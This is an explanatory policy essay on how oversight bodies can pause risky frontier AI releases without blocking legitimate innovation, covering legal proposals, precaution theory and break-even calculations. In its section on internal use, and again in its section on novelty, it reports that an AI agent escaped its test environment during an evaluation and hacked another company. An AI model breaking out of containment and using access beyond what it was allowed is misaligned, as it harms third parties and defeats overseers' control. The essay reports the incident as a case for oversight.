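# Designing oversight bodies that can pause risky releases without blocking legitimate uncertain innovation

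## What a pause power is and the two mistakes it can make

A pause power is a public body's legal authority to order a company or laboratory to temporarily stop work on a technology. Governments have long held such powers over products that can kill people. The US Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold, and in March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several versions of a similar power over frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. These bodies usually have to decide before anyone knows for certain how dangerous a product is, and sometimes they will decide wrongly.

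A pause is a temporary order that stops or limits the development, internal use or release of a technology. The order includes an end date, a condition the developer can meet to end it, or both. A ban is a prohibition with no built-in end. In practice, an agency that keeps renewing a short pause without re-examining the facts has more or less imposed a ban. A pause can also be partial, such as an order that keeps a product from one group of customers or switches off one feature.

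A refused approval can have the same effect as a pause, but the legal default is reversed. When a product needs an agency's approval before it can be sold, the agency can hold it back by doing nothing, and the developer has to keep returning with evidence. To pause a product, the agency has to act, usually against a developer who was otherwise free to go ahead. A recall covers products people already have, as when a carmaker must find and repair the cars it sold. A fine punishes a breach but leaves the product where it is, so a rich enough company can treat it as a cost of doing business. Legislators also use fines to enforce pauses. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, a developer that violated an emergency order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section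 Summary*.

### Where an order can stop an AI model

The earliest point at which a body can order a pause is during training, when a developer uses enormous amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training to define which models a law covers. The threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A pause during training stops a danger before it fully exists, but this is also when the body knows least, because nobody can properly test an unfinished model.

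The next stage is internal use, when company staff run the model to test it, write code or help with research, but no customer has it yet. Things can already go wrong at this stage. In July 2026, an AI agent broke out of its test environment during an internal OpenAI evaluation and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A body with authority only over releases could not have paused this evaluation.

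Many developers then release the model to a small or vetted group. This is called a staged release if they widen access as evidence comes in. When "release" begins depends on how the law defines it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders for use, modification or copying, but not when it gives the model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore send a model to an outside testing group without having deployed it.

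In a public release, anyone can use the model, typically through a website, an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can cut off access for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the Commerce Department placed export controls on it. This makes a public release fairly easy to reverse, although a shutdown does not undo what users have already done with the model or erase the outputs they saved.

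Publishing the weights is different because anyone who downloads the files has a complete working copy of the model. They can run it on their own or rented hardware without contacting the developer, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and share it. The developer cannot shut those copies down. A website hosting the files can slow their spread by removing them, but it cannot delete copies people have already saved.

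A legal order has the same limit. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It would also cover versions they make by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another. The order appears not to cover someone unconnected to the developer who downloaded the weights before it was issued. Even if a law did cover that person, authorities would have to find them, possibly in another country. Stolen weights create the same problem even if the developer never published them, so secure storage still matters after a body pauses a model.

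As a model moves from training toward wide use, the body has more evidence but less ability to reverse a mistake. A late pause can still achieve something before release, or after a public release if the model is hosted. Once the weights are out, a pause can do little more than stop the developer from publishing the next version.

### Wrongful pauses and missed dangers

A missed danger is a release that went ahead when someone should have stopped it. Thalidomide is the standard example from medicine. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time the company withdrew it in late 1961, the drug had caused severe birth defects, most visibly malformed limbs, in thousands of children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety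 data and never approved it.

A wrongful pause is the opposite mistake, stopping a release that was safe enough to go ahead. Suppose a body halts a model that helps chemists design medicines, because an early test suggests it also helps amateurs make nerve agents. Four months later, a larger test finds that amateurs get no further with the model than with a textbook. The body may have acted sensibly on what it knew, but the pause was still wrongful, and the chemists lost four months. Such cases are harder to find in the historical record than cases like thalidomide. That is weak evidence that they are rarer, because the children thalidomide harmed could be counted and photographed, while nobody can identify the patients who would have had a medicine four months sooner.

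Why not just avoid both mistakes? The trouble is that the evidence for safe and dangerous products overlaps. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe enough to release and 100 are not. A test gives each model a risk score, and the body stops every model that scores above some cutoff. Dangerous models score higher on average, but some safe models look alarming and some dangerous ones look fine. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two averages lie two standard deviations apart, the results come out like this:

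| Test and cutoff | Safe models stopped (of 900) | Dangerous models released (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original test, low cutoff | 278 | 7 |
| Original test, middle cutoff | 143 | 16 |
| Original test, high cutoff | 60 | 31 |
| Better test, middle cutoff | 60 | 7 |

The three cutoffs for the original test sit 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations above the average safe score. If *t* is the cutoff and *d* is the distance between the safe and dangerous averages, the body stops a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of the safe models and releases a share Φ(*t* − *d*) of the dangerous ones, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Raising *t* means the body stops fewer safe models but releases more dangerous ones. Being stricter or more lenient only moves the body among the first three rows of the table. Reaching the last row requires a larger *d*, meaning a test that separates the two groups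 better. The better test in the table puts the averages three standard deviations apart, with the cutoff halfway between them.

In the middle row, the body classifies about 84% of each group correctly, yet it stops 143 safe models and only 84 dangerous ones. Most of its pauses are wrongful because most of the models were safe. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the table does not show.

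Real cases are messier. There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier models, nobody knows the shape of the curves, and "dangerous" is a matter of degree. The trade-off still usually holds, although a badly run body might reduce both mistakes at once just by reading the evidence it already has. A pause can itself produce better evidence if someone uses the time to test the model. Otherwise, the body will face the same decision some months later with the same information.

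### US law and proposals in early December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no US statute gave any agency a general power to pause an AI model. The closest equivalent was a voluntary review that President Donald Trump created on June 2, 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

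The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. If government testers found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not let them require it. They would have to look for that authority in another law, such as export controls, that Congress wrote for a different purpose.

Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered making the reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. Trump had also postponed a signing planned for May 21, saying that parts of the order might get in the way of the US lead over China. The review period was cut from a planned 90 days to 30, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary also suggests that participation may prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses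 risks its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That is plausible, but the forecast was made soon after the signing, and such pressure would get a model into the review without giving anyone the power to stop it afterwards. Roll Call also reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order but wanted to go further, through an earlier bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department conduct compulsory reviews.

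State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These requirements can give a government better evidence, but none of them by itself gives it the power to halt a release. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

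The main proposals for a federal power to stop a model were still only proposals in early December:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and had gone no further than referral to two House committees in the early September record of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
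- Trahan put forward revisions to the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, which Congress had not adopted.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced on July 23, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported, and it remained a bill.
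- A Senate draft under negotiation between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, though the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.
- Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill of its own in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, and which remained a company's proposal rather than law.
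- The SAFE AI Act existed only as an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released on November 19 with a promise of emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

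## Governing under uncertainty is different from avoiding uncertain activity

Under any of the bills before Congress, officials would sometimes have to decide about a model before anyone had finished testing it. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology. Outside testers spent two weeks with it and found no sign that it helps amateurs make a pathogen more dangerous, but two weeks is too short to rule that out. One oversight body might refuse the release until the developer proves that the model cannot give such help. Another might let a few hundred vetted laboratories use the model, pay for a larger test in the meantime, and order a pause if the results point to serious harm.

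The body that refuses is avoiding uncertain activity. It rejects products that haven't been proved safe, and since nobody can prove much about a product that nobody has used, it will reject almost anything new. The body that tests governs under uncertainty by acting on evidence of serious harm, limiting how many people face the danger while the evidence is thin, and spending time and money on getting more. It can still be strict. If the testers had watched the model talk an amateur through a dangerous step, the body could stop the release at once, without waiting for proof that anyone would misuse it.

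### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer, for example, cannot say which houses will burn down this year but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. Releasing a new frontier model is closer to uncertainty than to risk.

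Uncertainty comes in degrees. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes bounded uncertainty, where analysts can say that the chance of a disaster is between, for example, 1% and 5%, but not where in that range it lies. Under ignorance, they cannot even list the possible harms. Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give a range, which is sometimes all they need. In one of his examples, a technology has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, with no probabilities given. Banning it would still be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. When the ranges of costs and benefits overlap, this comparison is not enough, and officials have to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be.

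Knight also listed six ways of dealing with uncertainty, the last of which was steering toward less uncertain activities. The others were pooling many cases, leaving the uncertainty to people better placed to bear it, gaining more control over events, predicting better, and spreading losses over more people. Knight was writing about businesses, but several of these methods also apply to a public body. A larger test improves prediction, and a safeguard that the developer can tighten gives more control.

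Over time, better knowledge may turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, which is the best argument for delaying a decision. But Sunstein cautions that delay has its own drawbacks, and that officials who lack the information to decide will usually also lack the information to assess those drawbacks.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have mostly debated these questions under the name of the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. They adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under this form, officials can't justify inaction by uncertainty alone, but they still have to decide whether to act in each case.

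The strong form of the precautionary principle goes further, placing the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists adopted this position in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration. The UN's World Charter for Nature had gone at least as far in 1982, stating that activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their possible harms. Read literally, that is a rule against uncertain activity.

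In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) interprets the strong form of the principle as a call to regulate any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He accepts the weak form, calling it a truism but a useful one, because companies with something to lose tend to demand unambiguous proof of harm before anyone regulates them. Applying the weak form, he says, is mainly a matter of matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls.

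That ladder is a fair outline of governing under uncertainty, but it omits the size of the harm. Weak evidence that a product could start an epidemic belongs on a different rung from weak evidence that it causes rashes.

### Two sets of rules for acting on incomplete evidence

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is one of the more careful attempts to turn the idea into a procedure. Before officials rely on the principle, they should have identified a possible harmful effect and obtained a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. The evaluation should leave "reasonable grounds for concern" but not enough certainty to determine the risk. A product does not meet that description just by being new. Any measure the officials then take should be:

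- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, which includes considering less restrictive options, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure, that would protect people equally well;
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable cases get comparable treatment;
- consistent with measures already in force in similar areas, including areas where the data are complete;
- based on a look at the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, with non-economic effects included;
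- open to review as new scientific data come in;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

Under the Commission's approach, makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that their products are safe, because these need approval before sale. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to show the danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, confirms that officials acting under the principle may shift this burden to the producer, but only case by case.

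The weakness in the Commission's scheme is that it sets no time limit. A measure can stay in force for as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk looks too high, so its end depends on scientific progress. The Commission says that budgets and political priorities should not excuse slow research, but a body with little interest in the answer could still keep a "provisional" order in force for years.

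International trade law lets countries act on uncertain evidence but gives them a duty to investigate. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests and contaminated food. A country normally may not maintain such a rule without sufficient scientific evidence, according to the text published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Article 5.7 makes an exception for emergencies and other cases where the evidence is insufficient. Prevost (2005) gives the example of officials who find insects around a harbor and act before inspectors have identified the pest.

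A measure must meet four requirements to qualify for the exception in Article 5.7. The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the government must base the measure on the pertinent information available. To keep the measure in place, the government must also seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period. How long is reasonable depends partly on how hard the information is to get. The WTO's Appellate Body set out this test in a case about Japan, which had required exporters to prove separately for each variety of fruit that their pest treatments worked. Japan could not rely on the exception because it had neither sought the missing evidence nor reviewed the measure in time.

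A government may take a justified provisional measure and then never do the follow-up research. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, argues that the violation is the missing research, and that the original measure does not become unlawful because of it. The remedy would be to make the government do the research. Applied to a pause, this rule would keep a developer waiting while the oversight body finished its overdue work. If the pause lapsed instead, a dangerous product could be released because an office missed a deadline. A law that allows provisional pauses should choose one of these rules, or a compromise between them, before the first case arises.

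### Does strong precaution rule out everything?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that nobody can follow it. Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so an official who may not take any unproven risk has no permitted course of action. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested medicines but also keeps good medicines from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

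Sunstein's most detailed example is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001, officials were debating whether to cut the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. By his account, the stricter limit might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force some local water systems to close, and that households would then dig private wells containing even more arsenic. Because the stricter limit could also increase some people's exposure, it was unclear which limit was the precautionary one.

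Sunstein argues that precaution seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, assume nature is benign, and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than about larger familiar ones. A reviewer who can picture the people a new model would harm, but not those it would help, will feel that caution can only mean holding it back.

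This seems to me decisive against any general rule of avoiding unproven risks.

That argument is much weaker when a law names the harm officials should guard against, such as the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act, because officials can then act on that harm without avoiding every other risk. Legislators have still chosen whose risks count, and they should be ready to defend that choice.

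Defenders of precaution also reply that wrongly allowing a release is often worse than wrongly delaying one, because some harms are irreversible. A body that wrongly delays a model can lift the order next month, but nobody can recall every copy of published weights that turn out to be dangerous. The difference grows when the risk is repeated. A society that takes a 1% chance of an ordinary loss a hundred times will suffer one such loss on average, and recover. If the loss is irreversible and the chances are independent, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

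The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made this reply more precise, as Sunstein discusses in *‘We simply do not know’*. Suppose one gamble either pays you $100 or gets you shot, another either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist, and the odds of both are unknown. Taking the second gamble looks sensible. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner says that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The threat must also be credible, which excludes merely imagined catastrophes.

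The condition about gains is the hard one to meet. Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of precaution, points out that removing the worst cases from AI would also remove very large benefits to health, safety and wealth, and that a society that paid to eliminate every possible catastrophe might have nothing left for the dangers it knows are likely. Yet he accepts strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

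Irreversibility still needs careful handling because delay can be irreversible too. A patient who dies in March gains nothing from a drug approved in June. An engineered pathogen poses a further danger because it can spread beyond anyone's control and keep causing harm after people recognize the mistake.

### Permissionless innovation and the promise to fix it later

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with problems if they appear. He expects a precautionary default to bring fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth, and he credits the permissionless approach with much of the internet's success. The internet example has some force, because nobody in 1990 could have given a regulator a list of what people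 would do with the web, let alone shown that all of it was safe.

Thierer accepts some precautions. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* places the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene, but says regulators can meet it by showing that a development could have irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences. Drones flying just above airport runways might qualify. Most other commercial drones would not, and Reason criticized the Federal Aviation Administration's near-complete ban on them at the time. Thierer also conceded in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks AI experiments should go ahead unless there is a concrete, near-term threat, with targeted laws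 for specific abuses.

The weak point in governing under uncertainty is the promise to fix problems later. That works when harm shows up quickly, can be traced to its cause, and can still be repaired, but often it can't be. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is about what its subtitle calls the dilemma of knowledge and control: early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. An innovation's benefits also tend to be concrete, immediate, and enjoyed by particular people, who will then resist giving them up.

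Thierer's exception also leaves out delayed harms, because it requires the danger to be "immediate." Asbestos can cause a fatal cancer decades after someone breathes in the fibers, so its danger was irreversible and, across millions of workers, catastrophic, but not immediate. As the European Commission observed, a long-delayed harm can be reduced only at the time of exposure.

Without that word, Thierer's exception comes close to Sunstein's. Both would let officials stop a product over a credible threat of irreversible catastrophe. They could still disagree about how much evidence makes a threat credible and who has to produce that evidence when the developer holds most of the data.

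### Novelty, difficulty, controversy and danger

Reviewers can easily mistake novelty, difficulty or controversy for danger. A product is novel if it has no track record, difficult if experts struggle to build or understand it, and controversial if many people object to it. It is dangerous if it could cause serious harm by some route that a reviewer can describe. A frontier model may be all of these at once, so it helps to look at cases that have only some of these properties.

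Suppose a laboratory invents a new method of training AI models and tries it on a small model, far less capable than ones already in public use, on computers with no outside connection. Only one of the five reviewers can follow the mathematics, and nobody can predict how the model will behave. The harm is still bounded, because at worst the laboratory wastes some computing time on a model that does not work. A moratorium on the whole line of research would stop this experiment along with any dangerous ones. The reviewers should instead focus on checking that the harm is bounded, since OpenAI's agent was also supposed to stay inside its test environment in July 2026, and it got out. The other four reviewers' confusion is not evidence of danger, but a hard proposal may hide one, so they should find someone else who can follow the mathematics.

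In a hypothetical study that is merely unpopular, a university wants to ask 200 adult volunteers whether they would let an AI model advise doctors on ending a dying relative's treatment. No patient is involved, and the volunteers can leave whenever they like. A newspaper runs an angry story, and thousands of people sign a petition against the study. The likely harm is that some volunteers get upset, which the researchers can reduce with a clear warning and someone to talk to afterwards. The reviewers can't judge the hazard from the number of signatures, but they should still read the complaints in case one points to a hazard they missed, such as the effect on a recently bereaved volunteer.

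Asbestos is the reverse case. Builders had used it for generations, it was easy to understand, and for much of that time few people outside medicine objected to it, but it was lethal. Sunstein cites a collection of case studies, including one on asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to real risks. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* repeats a similar example from Sunstein's work, tobacco, which is natural and familiar but causes cancer. An oversight body that looks for danger mainly among new things would miss both.

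Knowing that something is dangerous is not enough to decide what to do about it. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because some of the likely substitutes could also cause cancer.

Novelty should still affect how a reviewer works. Without comparable past cases, the range of possible outcomes is wider and a good test is more valuable. Reviewers therefore have reason to look harder at a novel release and perhaps to start with fewer users, but they should stop it only when someone finds a credible route to serious harm.

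### Questions that separate "we do not know" from "we have reason to fear"

A reviewer who is inclined to recommend a pause can ask:

- **What is the harm, and how would it happen?** If the answer stops at "something could go wrong", the body has a reason to commission a test. It does not yet have a reason to fear this product.
- **Would we see the same evidence if the product were safe?** A warning sign that appears in half of all harmless models says little about this one.
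- **Has anyone looked, and could they have found it?** A clean result from a test that usually catches the problem is reassuring. A clean result from a two-day test, or from testers whom the developer kept away from the full model, leaves the body roughly where it started.
- **How bad is the worst credible outcome, and could anyone undo it?** The worse and more permanent the harm, the less evidence a body should need before it limits exposure.
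- **Would we object to an old and popular product on the same evidence?** If not, the objection may be to novelty or controversy.
- **Who is worse off if we stop it, and what will they use instead?** The substitute may be more dangerous than the product.
- **What result would change our minds, who could get it, and by when?** If no result would, more testing will not help, and the reviewer should say openly what the objection is.

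## Working out when a pause is worth its cost

Once a reviewer has found a credible way a product could cause serious harm, the body has to decide whether that harm is likely enough to justify ordering a pause. The right cutoff depends on how much harm a pause would prevent if the product is dangerous, and how much would be lost by pausing if it is safe.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance that a release is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, *r* the share of that harm a pause would avert, and *C* the cost of delaying a safe release. If the body lets the release go ahead, the expected loss is *pH*. If it orders a pause, a dangerous product still does whatever harm the pause fails to avert, and a safe product reaches people late, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*C*. The pause has the smaller expected loss when

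*p* · *r* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *C* / (*rH* + *C*)

The delay cost *C* is what people lose by getting the product late, which is usually much less than the product is worth. The share *r* is easy to overestimate. It shrinks if a rival is about to release a similar model, if copies are already in circulation, or if nobody will use the time to fix anything.

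In a hypothetical case, a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, a three-month pause would avert 60% of it, and delaying a safe model for three months would cost $300 million. The pause would avert $6 billion of harm, which is 20 times the cost of the delay. Pausing therefore breaks even when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 20, which makes *p*\* about 4.8%. A body that paused only when danger was more likely than not would be acting as if the delay cost $6 billion instead of $300 million.

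Suppose a narrower order would keep the model from the general public but let vetted customers use it. It would avert only half the harm, but delaying a safe model under this order would cost only $30 million, so the threshold drops to about 0.6%. At a 10% chance of danger, both orders pass their thresholds, so the body has to compare them. The full pause averts another $1 billion of harm but adds $270 million of delay cost, so it is better only when *p* is above 270/1,270, or about 21%. At 10%, the narrower order is therefore better, even though the full pause passes its own threshold.

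### False alarms and the value of a test

Suppose the body initially estimates a 3% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. That is below 4.8%, so the full pause is not worth its cost yet. The body also has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Out of 100 such releases, 3 will be dangerous on average and 97 safe. The test flags 2.4 of the dangerous models and 9.7 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 2.4/12.1, or about 20%. Of the 87.9 models that pass, 0.6, or about 0.7%, are dangerous.

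Four out of five flags are false alarms because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. Pausing every flagged model is still worthwhile with these numbers, because over 100 releases it averts $14.4 billion of harm and costs $2.9 billion in delay. Judging the body only by its share of wrongful pauses would make it seem to be doing badly.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were also as accurate as the first, a second flag would raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 66%. Two tests that use the same method will tend to fail on the same models, so a second flag would add little evidence.

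The next table gives the expected gain per model from four policies, compared with releasing every model immediately. It leaves out the cost of running the test.

| Policy | Expected gain per model |
|---|---:|
| Full pause for every model | −$111 million |
| Test first, full pause if flagged | $115 million |
| Narrower order for every model | $121 million |
| Test first, narrower order if flagged | $117 million |

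The value of information is how much the information improves a decision's outcome on average. If the body can order only a full pause, it should let an untested model go ahead, for a gain of zero, so the test is worth $115 million. A perfect test would be worth $180 million. Holding a model for two weeks to run the test might cost $20 million if the model is safe, which is well below the test's value. A body can therefore have good reason to order a short hold for testing when the evidence does not yet justify a long pause.

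If the narrower order is available, the same test has no value. A model that passes still has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, just above the 0.6% threshold, so the body should issue the narrower order whatever the result. But if that order averted 40% of the harm instead of 50%, its threshold would be about 0.74%, and the body should allow the release of a model that passes.

### A judge's version of the same rule

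Judges face this problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a trial can settle who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote the choice as a formula. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor, and the distributor wanted the contract kept alive until trial. Posner's rule was to grant the injunction only if

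*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*𝒹

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and *H*𝒹 is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. Replacing these with *p*, *rH* and *C* gives the rule for a pause.

However, an injunction comes with a trial that eventually replaces the guess about *P* with a verdict, whereas a pause may end without anyone learning whether the product was dangerous. The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond to cover damages if the injunction proved wrongful. Unless a law provides similar protection for pauses, a developer with a safe model and its customers must bear their own losses.

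Posner put no numbers into the formula. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and he hesitated to call the likely harm great. He wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and that its factors usually cannot be quantified. Judge Swygert, dissenting, asked why the court should then bother with it, and complained that nobody had explained how to measure its terms. Even with hindsight, the two judges could not agree on how much the injunction had harmed the defendant, a manufacturer that filed for bankruptcy two months later. Swygert thought the injunction might have helped destroy the company, while Posner was deeply skeptical that it had caused the filing.

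The formula did not replace the older test, in which judges weigh the same factors in words. The same court soon reaffirmed that test, as Judge Will noted when concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*. A law review article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called Posner's efforts "an abomination in theory and practice."

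When an oversight body has to write down rough values for *p*, *r*, *H* and *C*, its critics can dispute specific numbers. Swygert was right that the formula doesn't measure anything, but a judge who weighs harms in words is also comparing unmeasured quantities, and other people have a harder time seeing which of them the decision depended on.

### How much evidence should a drug need?

Medicine has far better data, so researchers there can put numbers on both mistakes. In a typical drug trial, the Food and Drug Administration accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the rate that would minimize the total expected harm to patients.

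The method is easiest to follow in an earlier version by two of the three, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They assumed even odds that a new drug works. If the agency approves a drug that doesn't, patients suffer side effects for nothing, which the researchers scored at 0.07 per patient on a scale where 1 is death. If the agency rejects a drug that works, patients are left with the disease. They scored each disease from its deaths and disability in the United States in 2010. A larger trial makes both mistakes rarer, but it also exposes more people to a drug that may not work and delays one that does. Some of their results were:

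| Disease | Severity score | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the published version, Isakov and colleagues gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the usual 2.5% threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

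Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the usual standard to find the kind of disease for which it would be correct. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, the answer was a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity score of 0.02. The mildest of the 25 major diseases they studied scored 0.04. An oversight body could likewise work out what its required level of proof implies about how bad delay and harm are, and then ask whether anyone believes it.

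The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The 2015 calculation counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm to each patient when an effective drug is rejected, although most effective drugs relieve only part of that burden. This biases the results toward leniency, especially for the deadliest diseases. The calculation also uses the same side-effect score for every drug. Still, the harms of wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a drug vary so much between diseases that a single evidence standard is hard to defend, and so is a single standard of proof for every kind of pause.

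The agency has moved a little in this direction. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarizes draft guidance, issued in January 2026, on methods that combine trial results with prior evidence. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the draft first describes calibrating such trials to the usual false-approval rate, but it also covers cases where the agency and the drug's sponsor agree to use a different standard, such as success criteria based on benefits and risks.

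### Producing the evidence

Officials can look up or update *p* only if somebody produces the evidence behind it, and the rules affect whether anyone does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a case where the best evidence comes from letting a few people use the product.

The model has one developer, a population of *N* identical households and two periods. Nobody knows how much harm the AI system does to people other than its users, but the total grows with the number of users. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is. In the first period, the developer can release the system to a test group, and a larger group is more likely to reveal the risk. In the second period, the release can expand or end, because the model treats release as reversible.

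If the expected benefit of one more user exceeds the expected harm to everyone, the regulator should allow full release at once. Otherwise it should allow a test, whose size depends on what the economists call the information benefit-cost ratio:

Λ = [β / (1 − β)] × (expected later gain per user) / (expected net loss per test user now)

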